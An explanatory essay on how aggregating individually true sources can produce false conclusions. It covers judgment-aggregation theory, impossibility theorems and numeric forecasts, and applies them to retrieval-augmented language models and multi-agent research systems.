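# How Combining Individually True Sources Can Produce a False Conclusion

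## What it means for true sources to yield a false conclusion

Courts, committees, encyclopedia editors and database engineers all combine information from several sources into one answer. That answer can include a false conclusion that appears in none of the sources, even though each source looks sound on its own. Legal scholars described one version of this problem in the 1980s, when they noticed that judges who each reason consistently can still reach a contradictory verdict by voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* covers the two theories that deal with such cases. Judgment aggregation studies how to turn several parties' judgments on related claims into a single set, and belief merging was developed by computer scientists for conflicting sensors and databases. Language models now do a great deal of this combining, and their material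 is messier because web pages rarely answer the same list of questions.

### Claims, consistency and support

A *source* is any document, person or software agent whose claims go into a combined answer, and a *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. Claims are *connected* when the truth of some restricts the truth of others. For example, anyone who accepts "it is raining" and "if it rains, the match is off" cannot reject "the match is off" without contradiction. A source's *judgment set* consists of its acceptances and rejections of the claims under consideration. The set is *consistent* if all the accepted claims could be true while all the rejected ones are false. A consistent set can still be mistaken, just as a witness can tell a consistent story and get every detail wrong.

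A set of claims *entails* a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all the claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if the university charges high fees, only the rich will enroll; the university charges high fees; therefore, only the rich will enroll. The argument is valid whether or not the university actually charges high fees. Validity guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the premises are, and this holds only "if we do not equivocate," that is, if the words mean the same thing in the premises and in the conclusion.

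*Support* is a looser relation. Sources support a conclusion if they state it, entail it, or make it likely enough to accept. In the last case, called inductive support, the conclusion can be false even if the sources are true. For example, if every swan observed so far has been white and Smoothy is a swan, then Smoothy is probably white but could be black. How likely the conclusion must be depends on the stakes, and no definition can set that threshold.

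### The systems that do the combining

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the simplest way to make a language model work from sources. The system searches the web or some other collection for passages that seem relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. This lets the model use information beyond its training and lets the reader check the answer against the sources.

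A *research agent* runs a longer version of the same process, in which one or more language models search for sources, read them and write a cited report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of labour that leading open-source systems share. A searcher condenses the retrieved pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. So the orchestrator often combines claims that other agents have already combined. The paper compares this to a game of telephone, because both content and citations can degrade at each hand-over. The usual measure of the finished report is *citation recall*, the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite.

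### Why something has to go wrong

Strictly speaking, true sources cannot lead to a false conclusion by valid reasoning. If every claim in every source is true, with its words, dates and conditions held fixed, then the combined claims are consistent because they are all true of the actual world. Anything they entail is also true, no matter how many sources are combined or how long the chain of reasoning is.

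If the conclusion is false all the same, then either one of the claims was false after all, or the conclusion did not follow, or some term changed its meaning on the way. (The swan case is an instance of the second. The conclusion did not strictly follow, though nobody reasoned badly in drawing it.)

"Individually true" has a strict and a loose reading, and much depends on which is meant. On the strict reading, every claim a source makes is true in the sense the source intended. On the loose reading, a source need only be coherent and mostly right, or a sentence taken from it need only have been accurate in its original context. People who call their sources "sound" generally use the loose reading, often without noticing.

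### Three routes to the false conclusion

**(a) Picking claims one by one from sources that disagree.** Four friends advise an organiser on whether Sunday lunch on an island will work. It will work if and only if the ferry runs, the harbour road is open, the restaurant is open and a table is free. Each friend doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other three, so each concludes that lunch is off. The organiser counts the votes on each condition separately, finds three to one in favour of each, and sets out believing lunch will work. In fact the ferry is not running, though the other three conditions hold. The friend who doubted the ferry was right about everything. The other three friends were each wrong about the ferry and the condition they doubted, but right about the other two conditions and about lunch being off. The organiser has reached a false conclusion that all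 four sources rejected.

Some real software works like this organiser. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes a language-model pipeline for explaining patterns in data, such as why customers leave. It splits a collection of explanations into atomic claims and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations. The rationale is that a claim that recurs across many independently started explanations probably reflects something real. That is reasonable for each claim on its own, but the pipeline counts each claim separately, so the claims it keeps may never have appeared together in any one explanation.

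Most summarisers have no visible rule for settling conflicts between documents. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, treat each document as a set of beliefs and argue that language models tend to settle these conflicts silently, as they write. In their collection of film reviews, critics openly contradicted one another on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films.

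**(b) Filling a gap with a link that no source establishes.** A café was shut on Tuesday. A health inspector visited the street on Tuesday. A reader concludes that the inspector shut the café, but it was shut because the owner was at a wedding. Both statements are true on the strict reading, and the reader added the false link. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models make the same mistake with truthful fragments from news events. For instance, from fragments saying that a police officer was present at the start of an attack and was later reported dead, a model concludes that the officer was the first victim.

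The link can be as small as a conjunction. Wikipedia's no original research policy illustrates this with two facts about the United Nations: its stated aim is to keep the peace, and there have been 160 wars since its creation. Joining them with "but" implies that the UN has failed. The same facts imply that it has done rather well if the sentence says there have been "only" 160 wars.

Accurate statements can also lead to a false conclusion when an answer leaves something out. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, put health queries to Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, two search services that use RAG. When they searched for a medically disputed diagnosis by name, both services always mentioned the dispute. When they asked for the symptoms of the same condition, Google's answers mentioned it for 56% of queries and Perplexity's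 for 69%. Every line of an answer can match its source, but if it lists the symptoms without mentioning the dispute, it leaves the patient to infer that doctors agree the condition exists. The services have changed since these figures were collected, in 2025 or earlier, but even a strong model can produce this kind of omission.

**(c) Joining statements that differ in who, when or what they are about.** One receptionist says that Dr Patel has the test results. Another says that Dr Patel is away until Monday. The patient concludes that the results will have to wait, but the practice employs two Dr Patels. Each receptionist told the truth about a different person, and the equivocation arises when the patient combines their statements.

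*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) found that language models can combine true facts into a false account. The models wrote biographies from retrieved Wikipedia passages, using 500 names that each belong to more than one person. One model wrote of a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first is a swimmer's birth year and the second is the year a figure in American football died, so the man in the biography never existed. The models were open models from the Llama 2 generation, and the ChatGPT of the time already did better, so the experiment is evidence that the failure occurs but little evidence of how often it occurs now.

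Shared names are only one source of such mismatches. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, sort conflicts between retrieved texts into six kinds, three of which belong to this route: ambiguity (two things with the same name), time (a statement that used to be true but no longer is) and granularity (two statements at different levels of detail). In their medical examples of granularity, one text gives a broad syndrome and another names the specific pathogen behind it. Both diagnoses are correct, so a reader who thinks they conflict will reject a true statement. On the conflicts over time, GPT-5 did best of the seven models they tested, choosing the right answer in 68.0% of cases. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and stronger models have followed it, but the result shows that the difficulty persisted after the generation of models that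 Chiang and Lee studied.

### What the formal theorems cover

The best-known mathematics in this area applies to route (a) but not to the other two. To see why, suppose that all the sources answer the same list of yes-or-no questions, each with one true answer. Sources that are right about everything give identical answers, so voting among them changes nothing. If more than half of the sources are right about everything, the majority answer to every question is true, and true answers cannot contradict one another. So majority answers can contradict one another only if at least half of the sources are wrong about something. On the island trip, three of the four sources were wrong about something.

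Wholly true sources that address different questions also cannot contradict one another, but they can leave gaps between them. Route (b) starts from these gaps.

The theorems of judgment aggregation assume sources of the first type, in which each party gives a complete and consistent set of judgments on a shared list of claims, and the parties may disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the claims are sufficiently connected, no rule that settles each claim separately and respects unanimity can return complete and consistent judgments for every such group, unless it copies one member. The theorems don't cover the link a reader invents between the inspector and the closed café, because that link is in nobody's judgment set. They also can't represent the mix-up between the two Dr Patels, because a letter such as $p$ stands for one fixed proposition throughout, and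 claims about different people would need different letters, $p$ and $p'$. The impossibility theorems therefore don't explain why a model drew a false inference from true fragments. They are also about consistency, and a consistent set of judgments may still be false.

### Supported or not, true or not

Whether the sources support a conclusion is a separate question from whether it is true, and common measures assess only support. Yang and colleagues, for example, score *faithfulness* as the proportion of an answer's claims that the given evidence supports, and they point out that an accurate answer will score badly if the evidence does not contain it.

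A conclusion can be true even when its sources don't establish it. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two bodies of medical literature that had never cited each other. One reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump together. The other reported that fish oil reduces both. Swanson proposed that fish oil might treat Raynaud's (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019, *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*). The two literatures made the idea worth testing but did not establish it, since a substance can correct a symptom of a disease without helping the patient. A clinical trial later validated the link, according to *Enriching plausible new hypothesis generation in PubMed*.

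| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | One source: the shop shuts whenever it snows. Another: it is snowing. Conclusion: the shop is shut. | Every swan observed so far has been white, and Smoothy is a swan. Conclusion: Smoothy is white. (Smoothy is black.) |
| **Unsupported** | Fish oil helps with Raynaud's disease, as the evidence stood in 1986. | A single Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. |

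An answer can be supported by its sources and still be false. This can happen when every source is true, and also when a source is mistaken and the answer repeats the mistake. Comparing the answer with its sources won't catch either case, because detecting the error takes further evidence about the world.

An *unsupported conclusion* is one that no source states and that the sources together do not establish. It differs from an *unheld conclusion*, which no single source accepts, whether or not the sources together establish it. The island lunch was both. The conclusion that the shop is shut is unheld because one source knows only the rule and the other knows only the weather, but the two together prove it. Logicians call this *distributed knowledge*. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi, 2023) explains that if one member of a group knows $p$ and another knows that $p$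 implies $q$, then knowledge of $q$ is distributed between them, and they can reach it by talking. Only truths count as knowledge in this framework, so $q$ is true. Crescenzi also proves that when the members are imperfect reasoners, giving one of them all the group's information may not be enough to draw every inference it allows, and two members may have to compare notes twice.

A system that refuses every conclusion that no source states gives all of this up. Wikipedia's policy bars editors from combining A and B to reach C unless a reliable source has already published the same argument, with an exception for routine calculations such as someone's age. The rule would exclude the inspector's reasoning for closing the café, and it would have excluded the fish-oil hypothesis until Swanson published it. This restriction may well be reasonable for an encyclopedia that strangers edit, because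 checking that a source states something is much easier than checking a stranger's reasoning. But a research agent under the same rule could not tell its user that the shop is shut.

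## Theory: why majorities over connected claims can contradict themselves

In the 1980s, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that judges' majority votes can contradict each other. Their standard example is a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. Judge 1 thinks both conditions hold, so finds the defendant liable. Judge 2 thinks the contract was valid but that the defendant kept to it. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but that the contract was void. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each condition and then apply the law, both conditions pass two to one and the defendant loses.

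Kornhauser named this the *doctrinal paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces problems with the same structure to Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Voting on the verdict is a *conclusion-based procedure*, and voting on the conditions and deducing the verdict from them is a *premise-based procedure*. Mongin (2018) explains in *Judgment Aggregation* that the conclusion-based procedure respects what the judges think of the case as a whole, while the premise-based procedure gives the court reasons for its verdict. Legal scholars have not settled which is better.

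In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem to any group that has to take a position on related questions. The lawyers had studied how two voting procedures could give different verdicts, whereas Pettit looked at whether all the claims that win a majority are consistent. In the contract case, majorities hold that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, that the law makes such a defendant liable, and that the defendant is not liable. Those four claims cannot all be true. Pettit used the term *discursive dilemma* for the fact that a group cannot always follow the majority on every claim and also keep its own claims consistent. This version of the problem doesn't require dividing claims into premises and conclusions, so it is easier to apply to documents, which rarely label their claims.

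Three claims are enough for majorities to contradict themselves. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give three experts' judgments about the year 2050. Let $p$ be the claim that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration, and $q$ the claim that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice.

| | $p$ | if $p$ then $q$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | yes |
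| Expert 2 | yes | no | no |
| Expert 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each expert's answers are consistent. Expert 2 expects the high concentration but thinks it won't melt the ice. Expert 3 agrees that such a concentration would melt the ice but doesn't expect it to occur. But the first two majority answers together imply $q$, which the majority rejects.

It takes at least three claims for majorities to contradict themselves, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That member is consistent and accepts both claims, so the two claims can be true together. Three majorities need not share a member, and in the table no expert accepts $p$, accepts "if $p$ then $q$" and rejects $q$. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, states the general condition using *minimally inconsistent* sets, which are contradictory but become consistent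 if any one claim is removed. Majority voting can produce a contradiction if and only if the claims under consideration, together with their negations, include a minimally inconsistent set of three or more claims.

### When every source rejects the conclusion

In the contract case, one of the three judges did find the defendant liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a stronger example. The employees of a company they own together must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so ($r$) exactly when three things are true: the danger is serious ($a$), the guard would work ($b$) and they can bear the loss of pay ($c$).

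| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each premise wins by two votes to one. A premise-based procedure therefore accepts $a$, $b$ and $c$ and deduces $r$, which all three employees reject. This unheld conclusion violates *unanimity preservation*, the property that the output never contains a claim every source rejects. The deduction is valid, but a different pair of employees backs each premise, so no employee accepts all three. The Sunday lunch on the island had the same structure, with one more condition and one more friend.

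Given the votes in the table, $r$ could be true or false. If exactly one premise is false, then $r$ is false and one employee was right about everything. If all three premises are true, then $r$ is true and each employee got it wrong because of a single mistake. $r$ is true in only one of the eight possible combinations of truth and falsehood for $a$, $b$ and $c$. The probability of that combination, given the votes, depends on how reliable and independent the employees are.

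Larger majorities don't remove the problem. Suppose a conclusion requires all of ten conditions, and each of ten sources disputes a different condition and supports the other nine. Each condition then has the support of nine sources, but all ten sources reject the conclusion. With $k$ conditions and $k$ sources arranged like this, the fraction of sources supporting each condition is $(k-1)/k$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. So nearly all the sources can support each claim in a report even though none of them supports the report as a whole.

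The reverse can happen when any one of several reasons would be enough for a conclusion. Suppose three referees want a journal to reject a paper, one because of its data, one because of its statistics and one because it lacks a control group. Each thinks the other two complaints are unfounded. If the editor has them vote on each complaint separately, every complaint loses two to one, and the editor accepts a paper that all three wanted to reject. As List and Pettit point out, the paradox affects reasoning with "or" as much as reasoning with "and". A premise-based procedure can therefore lose a conclusion that all the sources share, as well as produce one that none of them holds.

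The claims also don't have to come up at the same time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the members of a political party vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they vote on whether to cut other spending, and the earlier votes now bear on the answer. A majority might well oppose those cuts, even though each member has a consistent view of the budget. A research agent that writes a report section by section is in a similar position, because the claims it has already written limit what it can add to later sections without contradiction.

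### List and Pettit's theorem

These examples all use majority voting, so perhaps some other way of counting would avoid the problem. List and Pettit showed that a large family of procedures has it. They consider two or more sources and a list of claims that includes at least $P$, $Q$, "$P$ and $Q$", and the negation of "$P$ and $Q$". Each source's judgment set is consistent and *complete*, meaning that for every claim on the list the source accepts either the claim or its negation. A procedure takes the sources' judgment sets and returns one combined set. The theorem concerns four requirements:

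- *Universal domain*: the procedure gives an answer for every possible combination of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- *Anonymity*: the answer stays the same if the sources swap judgment sets with one another, so no source has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the verdict on a claim depends only on which sources accept that claim, and two claims accepted by exactly the same sources get the same verdict.
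- *Collective rationality*: the combined set is itself complete and consistent, and contains every claim on the list that follows from the claims it accepts.

No procedure meets all four. (The last clause of collective rationality, known as *deductive closure*, matters because List and Pettit's formal definition of consistency only forbids accepting a claim along with its own negation. If "consistent" means "able to be true together", deductive closure follows from the rest.)

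The proof uses three sources. Source 1 accepts both $P$ and $Q$, Source 2 accepts only $P$, and Source 3 accepts only $Q$. Two sources therefore accept $P$, two accept $Q$, and two accept "not both $P$ and $Q$". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the verdict on a claim can depend only on how many sources accept it, so the procedure must accept all three claims or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations, "not $P$", "not $Q$" and "both $P$ and $Q$", which is also a contradiction.

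For a larger odd number of sources, we can add the extra ones in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both $P$ and $Q$ and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one vote to each of the three claims, so the totals stay equal. For an even number of sources, an equal split on "$P$ and $Q$" is enough. That claim and its negation then get equal votes, so the procedure must accept both or neither.

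This argument applies whatever the procedure's threshold. A procedure that requires two-thirds support fails, and one that requires unanimity also fails because it leaves disputed claims undecided. A procedure that accepts anything a single source says will sometimes accept both a claim and its negation.

The theorem implies that every such procedure fails for some combination of sources, but not that any particular set of documents will cause a failure. When the sources largely agree, majority voting may work well. List and Pettit also describe ways for groups to avoid the problem, each of which gives up one of the requirements.

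A critic would attack the systematicity requirement first, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. It forbids different standards of proof for different claims, but an editor could reasonably want more sources for "the bridge is about to collapse" than for "the bridge is green". The theorem would be much less worrying if it depended on forbidding this.

### Which sets of claims cause the problem

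Later theorems replace the requirement of a uniform standard with unanimity preservation, which majority voting satisfies whenever it is applied to each claim separately. They keep the requirement of *independence*, which means that the verdict on each claim depends only on what the sources say about that claim. This claim-by-claim aggregation allows a high threshold for one claim and a low threshold for another.

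The best known of these results is that only copying a single source works once the claims are sufficiently connected. Several groups of researchers proved slightly different forms of this result, which Mongin calls the "canonical theorem". A procedure that copies the same source every time is called a *dictatorship*. An example is a summariser that always repeats its top search result.

The lists that are connected enough are called *path-connected*. On such a list, a series of logical steps leads from any claim to any other, and each step may use other claims on the list as helpers. The helpers must be compatible with the claim at the start of the step and, separately, with the denial of the claim at the end.

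The contract case shows what this involves, provided the legal rule itself is one of the claims in dispute. The list then contains four claims (the contract was valid, the defendant broke it, the defendant is liable, and the legal rule is correct) and their negations. On this list there is even a path from "the contract was not valid" to "the contract was valid":

1. Start with "the contract was not valid" and add the helper "the defendant is liable". The legal rule allows liability only under a valid contract, so the rule must be incorrect.
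2. Start again with "the legal rule is incorrect" and add the helper "the defendant is not liable". If either condition had failed, the rule would have given the right result. So both conditions must hold, and the contract was valid.

The two helper claims contradict each other, so nobody could use this as a single argument. But it shows how tightly the claims constrain one another, and when claims are this tightly connected, the only aggregation rules left are dictatorships.

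Now suppose that all the judges take the legal rule for granted and vote only on validity, breach and liability. The paths from negative claims to positive ones disappear, as Dietrich and List observe in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* for the equivalent list $a$, $b$ and "$a$ and $b$". In this case there is a claim-by-claim procedure that treats the judges equally and never contradicts itself. It accepts each of the three positive claims if every judge accepts it, and otherwise accepts the negation. If all the judges accept validity and all accept breach, then they all accept liability as well, so the answers always fit together. The drawback is that one doubter can defeat a claim that everyone else accepts. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this short list as an example where only dictatorships remain. That is true if one requires systematicity, but the procedure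 just described is a counterexample if one requires only independence.)

This difference matters for combining documents, because documents often disagree about the links between facts as well as about the facts themselves. Two economists may agree on how many homes a city built and what happened to rents, but disagree about whether the building caused the change. Treating the link as settled makes the problem easier, but the system then has to choose which link to accept.

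The list must also contain a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when some even number of its claims are negated. According to List, this technical condition fails only for very restricted lists, such as those whose claims use no logical connectives except "not" and "if and only if". The condition is unnecessary if the procedure is *monotonic*, meaning that extra support for an accepted claim never causes the procedure to reject it.

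The reason a single source ends up in control also explains what happens when sources are silent. A group of sources is a *winning coalition* for a claim if the procedure accepts the claim whenever everyone in the group accepts it and everyone else rejects it. On a path-connected list, a coalition that wins on one claim wins on all of them, because winning carries over from one claim to the next along a path. A winning coalition still wins if more sources join it.

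Take two winning coalitions, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and three claims, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, of which any two can be true but not all three. Suppose the sources in both coalitions accept $X$ and $Y$ but reject $Z$. The other members of $C_1$ accept $X$ and $Z$, and everyone else accepts $Y$ and $Z$. All of $C_1$ accepts $X$ and all of $C_2$ accepts $Y$, so the procedure accepts both claims and must reject $Z$. Only the sources in both coalitions reject $Z$, so the overlap of two winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition.

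Repeating this step leads to a smallest winning coalition, which is contained in all the others. If it had two or more members, they could disagree about a claim. Neither side would then include the whole coalition, so the procedure would leave the claim undecided. That would violate completeness, so the smallest winning coalition has just one member.

### Numbers, and sources that want to influence the answer

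Many claims that research systems combine are estimates rather than yes-or-no answers, and Dietrich and List's 2026 paper extends the theory to estimates. In the paper's main example, three experts forecast a country's productivity (GDP per worker), its number of workers and its GDP. All three agree that GDP is the product of the other two figures.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
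|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's productivity and worker figures multiply to that expert's GDP figure, but this fails when the figures are combined. The median productivity times the median number of workers is 2,756 billion euros, which is 144 billion less than the median GDP. The averages multiply to 3,090 billion, about 74 billion more than the average GDP. A report that gave the median of each column, citing three sources for every number, would contain an arithmetic contradiction found in none of its sources.

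Averaging numbers can cause a problem similar to the one in the vote on the pay rise. Two surveyors agree that a rectangular plot covers 100 square metres. One measures it as 25 metres by 4, and the other as 5 metres by 20. Averaging their lengths and widths gives a plot of 15 metres by 12, with an area of 180 square metres.

Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 says that this is unavoidable for a wide class of procedures. It applies whenever at least one minimal contradiction involves three or more variables. GDP qualifies, since no two of the three figures need clash but all three can. The theorem keeps universal domain, a consistent output, anonymity and claim-by-claim aggregation, and adds two conditions:

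- *Pairwise neutrality*: suppose the sources form two camps, each united behind one full set of answers, and one camp's answers win. If the camps exchange answers, the same camp must still win.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if a source changes its answers to match the combined answer, the combined answer doesn't change.

No procedure satisfies all six conditions. The cautious procedure for the three judges violates pairwise neutrality because a single judge who rejects everything overrules two who accept everything, but loses if the two sides swap answers. The median satisfies every condition except consistency. Averaging violates both consistency and reinforcement monotonicity. If half the sources give 10 and half give 20, the average is 15, but if one of the sources that gave 10 switches to 15, the average rises above 15.

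The experts can even disagree about the formula, for instance about whether $z$ is $x \times y$ or $x + y$. Dietrich and List handle this by adding a variable for the formula each expert accepts. Each expert's figures then only have to fit their own formula.

Dietrich and List argue that claim-by-claim aggregation protects against manipulation. This is a reason to keep the condition, even though it seems the obvious one to drop because it makes the combined figure for GDP ignore what the experts said about workers and productivity.

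List gives an example from the contract case. Under the premise-based procedure, the court would find the defendant liable, which Judge 3 thinks is wrong because the contract was void. Judge 3 believes the defendant did the forbidden act, but can vote that the defendant did not. The court then rejects that claim by two votes to one and reaches the verdict Judge 3 wanted. The false vote works only because the judges vote on the premises and not directly on liability.

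Theorem 2 generalizes this. A procedure is *manipulable* if some source can misreport its judgments to move the combined answer on some question closer to what it really believes. Any non-manipulable procedure that works for every combination of consistent sources must be claim-by-claim and satisfy reinforcement monotonicity. Averaging is easy to manipulate, because an expert who thinks the average is too low can raise it by reporting an exaggerated figure. The median resists this, because an expert whose estimate is already above the median cannot move it by reporting a higher one.

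Theorem 3 combines the two results. When three or more variables constrain one another, any procedure that satisfies universal domain, consistency, anonymity and pairwise neutrality can be manipulated. So designers who want to protect a system from slanted sources have a reason to choose claim-by-claim procedures, but these procedures produce contradictions.

How much this matters for documents depends on who writes them and what they know. Dietrich and List note that a source that could manipulate the result may choose not to, because it knows too little about the others' judgments or because it cares about being truthful. The author of a web page usually has no idea which other pages a system will retrieve alongside it, so a precise manipulation like Judge 3's is difficult. It is easier for someone who publishes dozens of pages on the same subject, or for an agent that can read the other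 agents' notes before submitting its own.

### Sources that stay silent

The theorems so far assume that every source answers every question, as judges must but documents need not. If a page about a museum's paintings doesn't mention the opening hours, that doesn't mean its author rejects the published hours. List and Pettit's formal model distinguishes not accepting a claim from accepting its negation, but their theorem removes this distinction by requiring every source to be complete, meaning that it accepts either the claim or its negation.

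In *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences* (2006), Gärdenfors called the requirement that the combined answer be complete "strong and unnatural" and suggested that the impossibility results depended on it. In his own model, both the sources and the combined answer may leave claims open. He still requires the combined answer to be consistent and to include everything that follows from what it accepts. The verdict on a claim may depend only on which sources accept the claim and which accept its negation.

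Dictatorship is no longer the only possibility, but the alternative is not much better. The procedure has to be an *oligarchy*, a fixed group of sources whose unanimous agreement is always enough for acceptance, while no group missing any of its members has this power. If all sources count equally, the group has to include all of them. By the argument about coalitions, winning coalitions still shrink to a smallest one, but that coalition can now have several members because the procedure may leave claims undecided.

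Gärdenfors's proof requires an infinite list of claims, which he defends as a technical idealisation. Dietrich and List's 2008 paper on judgment without full rationality removed that assumption. They studied claim-by-claim procedures that preserve unanimity and include the consequences of what they accept. They proved that on path-connected lists that also meet the even-number condition, such a procedure must accept exactly what all the oligarchs accept. They first allowed only the output to be incomplete, then allowed the sources to be incomplete too. If the procedure treats complete sources equally, it can accept only what every source accepts. Dietrich and List concluded that allowing incomplete answers "does not lead very far". Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman's 2010 paper on aggregation with abstentions also generalised the oligarchy result.

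Requiring unanimous acceptance is almost useless for a system that reads documents. If thirty pages each cover a different part of a subject, there may be no claim that all thirty state, and the report would then be empty. Practical systems accept claims with much less support, and they have to decide how to treat pages that don't mention a claim.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much depends on this decision. Four medical experts advise on which of four vaccines, A, B, C and D, work in people over 65. Two say that A and B work. The third says that A doesn't work but D does. The fourth says that A works, and that if B works then C does too. The encyclopedia uses the example to compare ways of merging databases, but the example also shows what happens under two simple ways of counting.

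| Claim | For | Against | Silent | More than half of all experts? | More than half of those who address it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| B works | 2 | 0 | 2 | no | yes |
| If B works, C works | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |
| D works | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

If a claim needs support from more than half of all the experts, only the claim that A works survives. If it needs support from more than half of the experts who address it, all four claims survive, and together they imply that C works too. Depending on the rule, the same advice therefore implies that one vaccine works or that four do. No expert accepts that C works; that conclusion comes from combining two experts' view of B with a link that only one expert asserted.

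The stricter count treats silence as rejection. Gärdenfors distinguishes two versions of the independence condition. On the strong version, the verdict depends only on which sources accept a claim, so nothing changes if the silent sources all start denying it. He considers this too strong and uses a weaker version that takes denials into account. But a filter that keeps only the claims repeated by enough sources satisfies the strong version, because it counts the sources that state a claim and does not distinguish those that deny it from those that do not address it.

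This makes such filters bad at preserving exceptions. Suppose ten pages say that a museum opens at ten o'clock, and one of them adds that it opens at noon in January. A filter that keeps claims found in more than half the pages, like the one in the explanation pipeline described earlier, will keep the usual opening time and drop the exception. Someone who asks about a visit on 5 January will be told to arrive two hours too early. The other nine pages omit the exception without denying it, as pages that state a general rule often do. The filter's output is also consistent, so a check for contradictions would miss the error.

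Counting only the pages that discuss January would keep the exception, by one vote to none, but it would also keep a mistake that appeared on only one page. The vote count is the same whether the museum's director wrote that page or someone confused the museum with another one, so a system needs other information to tell the two cases apart.

The museum example also shows a limit of the theorems. As Mongin explains, they assume a logic in which adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. Everyday rules don't work like that. "The museum opens at ten" is a good reason to expect it to be open at eleven on 5 January, until one learns about the winter hours. To apply the theorems, one has to decide what the nine brief pages mean. If they mean that the museum opens at ten every day of the year, they are false and the tenth page contradicts them. If they mean that it usually opens at ten, all ten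 pages are true, but the filter removed the only sentence that answers the visitor's question.

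## Theory: which combining procedures prevent the failure

Each impossibility theorem shows that no procedure can have all of a certain set of properties, so a designer who gives up one of them can choose from many procedures. A procedure passes the *consistency test* if its output never contradicts itself, and the *unanimity test* if it never accepts what every source rejects.

The three employees deciding whether to buy a safety guard are a convenient test case for combining procedures. Each premise ($a$, $b$ and $c$) has the support of two employees, but all three reject the conclusion $r$, which is true exactly when all the premises are. Except where the discussion concerns sources that are silent on some claims, every source below has a consistent view on every claim, and the sources agree on how the premises determine the conclusion.

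### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The premise-based procedure passes the consistency test if the premises are independent of one another, since every combination of verdicts on them is then possible. It fails the unanimity test, because it deduces $r$.

Trusting the best source on each point can have the same result. Suppose Employee 1 knows most about the danger and the loss of pay, and Employee 2 knows most about the guard. If each decides only the matters they know best, all three premises are accepted, and the company buys a guard that both employees advised against. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) shows that giving experts different weights on different premises is often enough to cause such conflicts. A research agent that looks up the most authoritative page for each step of an argument runs the same risk.

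Pigozzi and Hartmann point out in *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking* that the answer can also depend on which claims count as premises. Suppose three laboratories report on two tests, and the question is whether the tests agree. Lab 1 found both positive, Lab 2 found only the first positive, and Lab 3 found only the second positive. If the labs vote on each test, both come out positive, so the tests agree. If they vote instead on the two ways of agreeing, "both positive" and "both negative", they reject both, so the tests disagree.

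The same thing happens with numbers. In the GDP forecasts, multiplying the median productivity by the median workforce of 26 million gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. A designer who treated productivity and GDP as the premises would instead report a GDP of 2,900 billion and a workforce of about 27.4 million. Dietrich and List see no problem where some variables clearly determine the others, but they doubt that this is always the case in an economy or a climate.

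The conclusion-based procedure rejects $r$ by three votes to none and does not decide the premises. It passes both tests when there is only one conclusion to settle, but the result comes without reasons. If a report then adds the majority view on each premise to explain the result, the contradiction returns. Several connected conclusions can also contradict one another when each is decided by majority vote.

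Not everyone thinks that a unanimous rejection should be binding. Nehring argues that overruling one is hard to justify when a group is deciding about its own shared interests, as the employees are. The case against overruling is weaker for judges, who share responsibility for a decision that affects someone else. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) quotes Nehring's further argument that if the evidence for each premise is separate, the sources' views on the premises already contain all the relevant information, so a group can be right to overrule a conclusion that all its members drew. Document authors are usually more like the judges than the employees, so a failed unanimity test is only a warning sign.

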